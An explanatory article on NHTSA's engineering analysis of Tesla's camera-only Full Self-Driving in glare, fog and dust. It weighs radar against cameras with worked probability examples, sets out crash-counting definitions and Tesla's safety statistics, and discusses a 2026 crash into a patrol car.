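With the low threshold, the software misses very little, but five out of six warnings are false and drivers will probably start to ignore them. The high threshold makes warnings believable but gives the driver no warning in 40% of the dangerous minutes. Because bad visibility is rare, even a detector that is wrong in 1% of clear minutes gives more false warnings than correct ones.

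NHTSA asks for the numbers of correct detections, misses and false alarms, and for the number of training and test examples that contain fog, glare or dust. It also asks about every update since April 2023 that reduced false detections or unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether these updates caused the software to miss more real cases.

In 2024, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. A driver can notice a silent alert only by looking at the screen. One possible reason for the change is that the alert gave too many false alarms. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its reasons and for any studies of the effect on drivers.

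### The claim that photon counting removes glare

Tesla has also tried to reduce the effects of glare by improving the camera signal. On an earnings call in April 2025, it announced a breakthrough called "direct photon counting", which it said eliminates the degradation that glare causes. NHTSA has asked for a technical description, test results and a list of the cars and software versions that use it.

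The name suggests that the network receives the sensor's readings before the usual image processing. If so, it could use small differences in brightness that the processing removes. For example, a sensor that distinguishes 4,096 levels of brightness might record two surfaces as 3,001 and 3,007. Dividing by 16 to fit the common 256-level scale, and rounding down, turns both into 187, but a network that uses the original readings can still tell them apart. Similarly, software inside a thermal camera can detect a pedestrian who was hidden by the conversion to grey levels.

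"Eliminates" seems too strong, though, because reading the counts directly doesn't remove the photon noise from stray light or restore the detail lost in saturated pixels. A shorter exposure can prevent the saturation, as NHTSA implies in a footnote, but it doesn't remove the noise.

Tesla's tests might show that the remaining loss is too small to matter on most roads. NHTSA has asked Tesla to assess, for each crash in poor visibility, whether photon counting would have improved detection. The answers would be more useful than a general claim about glare, although they would be Tesla's assessment of its own product.

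### The "Radar Saves Us" document

During the preliminary evaluation, Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". In its July letter, NHTSA describes the document as particularly relevant to changes in the detection system and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of using cameras alone. The letter asks Tesla for the messages, test records and source data behind the document, and an explanation of how it relates to any design changes.

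Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) concludes that the document almost certainly contains an analysis in which radar detects dangers that cameras miss. Electrek, a news site openly critical of Tesla on this subject, had not seen the contents. NHTSA's interest makes the guess plausible, but the title is weak evidence of what the document contains. It might describe a few selected incidents, or a proposal that Tesla's engineers tested and rejected.

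Outsiders could learn more about sensors from some of NHTSA's less noticed requests. The agency asks for internal tests in poor visibility from before and after the 2021 change to cameras alone, and for any comparisons between configurations. These tests might compare similar cars from one manufacturer with and without radar. But the software probably changed along with the sensors, so a good comparison would need to run the same software version on both sets of sensors, or at least retrain it for each.

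NHTSA also asks how far away the system can detect an object, how far away it can classify one, and how accurately it measures relative speed, each in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. Asking for both distances is useful because a car might detect something 80 metres ahead but identify it as a pedestrian only at 40. Radar would mainly improve the detection distance and the speed measurement, since its resolution is too coarse to help much with classification.

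Tesla's answers were originally due on 12 August 2026. According to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), Tesla asked for six more weeks on eight of the 24 requests, and the regulator agreed the next day. This moved the deadline to 23 September for the requests about the radar document, photon counting, the tests around the 2021 change and the details of individual crashes. The answer on detection distances was still due in August.

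An engineering analysis is the last stage before NHTSA closes a case or seeks a recall, as Electrek explains. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, published after another Tesla crash in mid-October, described the analysis as still under way.

### Whether radar can make a car less safe

Musk has argued for years that adding other sensors to cameras is a mistake. The Verge's report on the opening of the investigation in 2024 quotes him calling sensor-based systems "doomed" and contrasts Tesla with Waymo, which combines cameras, radar and LiDAR. In private messages that Electrek published, he wrote, "Vision has become so good that radar actually reduces signal/noise". He expected a car with cameras alone to be safer than one with cameras and radar.

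In the same exchange, Musk conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but he said that no such radar existed. Electrek's editor replied that it did, and Musk did not respond to that. The site summarises this as a private admission that cameras plus radar are safer, but Musk's concession covered only high-resolution radar. Electrek also reports that Tesla engineers had tried to keep the radar because they feared crashes when rain or sun blinded the cameras.

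Because an extra sensor can do harm if the software gives it the wrong weight, Musk's claim is best understood as a claim about a particular radar and the software that has to interpret it. The case that matters is a conflict, in which the radar reports an obstacle and the camera reports an empty road. If the two sensors err independently, the odds that the obstacle is real are

odds = prior odds × (h/q) × (m/s)

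Here h is the chance that the radar reports a real obstacle, and q is the chance that it reports an obstacle when the road is empty. For the camera, m is the chance that it misses a real obstacle, and s is the chance that it correctly reports an empty road.

Suppose there is one obstacle for every 1,000 empty stretches of road, h is 0.9 and s is 1. An ordinary radar gives a false report on 1% of empty stretches, and a much better one on 0.01%. The camera misses 0.1% of obstacles in good light and 50% in strong glare. The chance that the radar is right then comes out as follows:

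| Radar | Good light | Strong glare |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.009% | 4.3% |
| High-resolution | 0.9% | 82% |

In good light, a car that braked whenever the ordinary radar contradicted the camera would brake needlessly about 11,000 times for every real obstacle, so Musk's objection is sound in those conditions. In glare, the same radar warning has a 1 in 23 chance of being right, which justifies slowing down but perhaps not an emergency stop, while with the better radar the car should brake.

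The figures are invented, but they help show what the disagreement is about. Both the quality of the radar and the state of the camera matter, but the software can take the camera's state into account only if it can tell that the camera is degraded. NHTSA suspects that FSD lacks this ability. If Tesla had kept its radar, the software would still have needed to detect degraded cameras, because if it had missed the glare, it might have dismissed a correct radar report as another false alarm.

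The finding that FSD lost track of vehicles is probably the strongest point in radar's favour. A car ahead is a large metal object, and Zhang and colleagues rate radar as unhampered by direct sun or ordinary fog. Radar might therefore have kept track of at least some of those vehicles. It would have been less certain to help the pedestrian, who reflects a weaker signal.

Complaints about vehicles other than Teslas also lend some support to the fear of false braking. Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking ‘has not progressed’ as expected* reports an investigation of certain Freightliner trucks, with 18 complaints that they braked for obstacles that weren't there. Some trucks came to a complete stop in their lane. Truck drivers have separately complained that braking systems react to overpass shadows.

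These complaints don't establish that radar is to blame. A shadow produces no radar echo, so a system that braked for one must have used a camera. But the overpass casting the shadow does return an echo, and a driver cannot tell from the cab whether the shadow or the overpass caused the braking. The Freightliner complaints do show that unnecessary braking is a real danger, which a designer has to weigh against the danger of missing an obstacle.

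Braking tests with the same obstacles and lighting for every car would allow a fairer comparison than complaints or crash reports. NHTSA's emergency-braking rule of May 2024 would have required automatic braking, including for pedestrians, on new light vehicles from September 2029. In November 2026, the agency postponed this to September 2031, with another year for small manufacturers. Carmakers might not have been able to comply in time, and the agency's administrator said the technology had not progressed as much as expected. Nearly all new light vehicles already have some form of automatic braking, so the difficulty is evidently making it reliable enough, whatever sensors a manufacturer chooses.

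### Missing crashes and missing comparisons

Nobody can rerun the nine crashes with radar switched on. An engineer could replay the camera recordings through new software, but a car without a working radar has no radar data to combine with them. A simulated radar signal would depend on assumptions about what the radar would have measured, and those assumptions are part of the dispute.

The number of crashes is also uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. The agency is reviewing six more recent incidents that may be related. According to a letter published by Senator Markey's office, a severe crash can also destroy the equipment that sends Tesla its data, so some of the worst crashes may never enter its automatic records.

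The existing records are hard for outsiders to use. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, report three more deaths in crashes for which federal filings listed one of Tesla's two driver-assistance systems as engaged. Redactions in those filings limit what the public can learn about the causes. Without information about the weather, the light and the camera's view, such crashes cannot be used as evidence about glare.

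The number of crashes attributed to FSD also depends on the definition used. NHTSA includes a crash if FSD was engaged at any time in the 15 seconds before it began. In its own safety statistics, Tesla counts a crash against FSD if the system was active in the last five seconds. If FSD loses its view in fog and the driver takes control eight seconds before hitting something, the crash appears in NHTSA's count but not in Tesla's.

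Tesla's statistics look very favourable to its cameras. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) gives the company's figures for 12 months in North America, which nobody has independently audited:

| Driving | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|
| Tesla with FSD engaged | 6,006,200 |
| Tesla driven manually, with active safety features | 2,031,221 |
| Average US driver, as estimated by Tesla | 660,164 |

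FSD's figure is nine times that of the average driver. But Teslas driven by hand do three times as well as the average, so a large part of the advantage does not come from FSD. Newer cars, safer roads, different drivers and automatic braking could all contribute. The remaining threefold difference may partly reflect where and when people switch FSD on. Comparing Tesla's collision rate with Waymo's would raise the same difficulty, because the two fleets differ in their maps, routes, speeds and supervision as well as in their sensors.

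A fleet can also have a low overall crash rate and still be dangerous in the rare conditions when its cameras can't see well. If 1% of miles are in heavy glare or fog and the risk of a crash there is ten times the usual level, the extra risk raises the overall crash rate by only 9%. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage by driving mode and model, but not by visibility, so even a complete answer wouldn't give a crash rate in glare.

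Version 15 of FSD, which reached its first customers in November 2026, may have changed the risk again. Tesla claims "25x better handling of safety critical cases" but has not defined those cases or stated the baseline, and the claim includes no separate results for glare, fog or dust. In the release notes, Tesla attributes the improvement to a new vision encoder, the part of the network that turns camera images into features. A better encoder could extract more from a hazy image, in which case older crashes would overstate the current risk.

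Early reports of a crash may not establish its cause. In Fairfield, California, on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through a closed section of freeway, past cones, flares and emergency lights, and hit a parked patrol car with two officers inside. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving (FSD) engaged. According to Digital Trends, investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active or found that poor visibility had contributed. Flares might have saturated part of the camera image, or the image might have been clear and the software might have misinterpreted the closure. Radar could have helped in the first case by measuring the distance to the patrol car, but it cannot determine that a line of cones marks a closed road.
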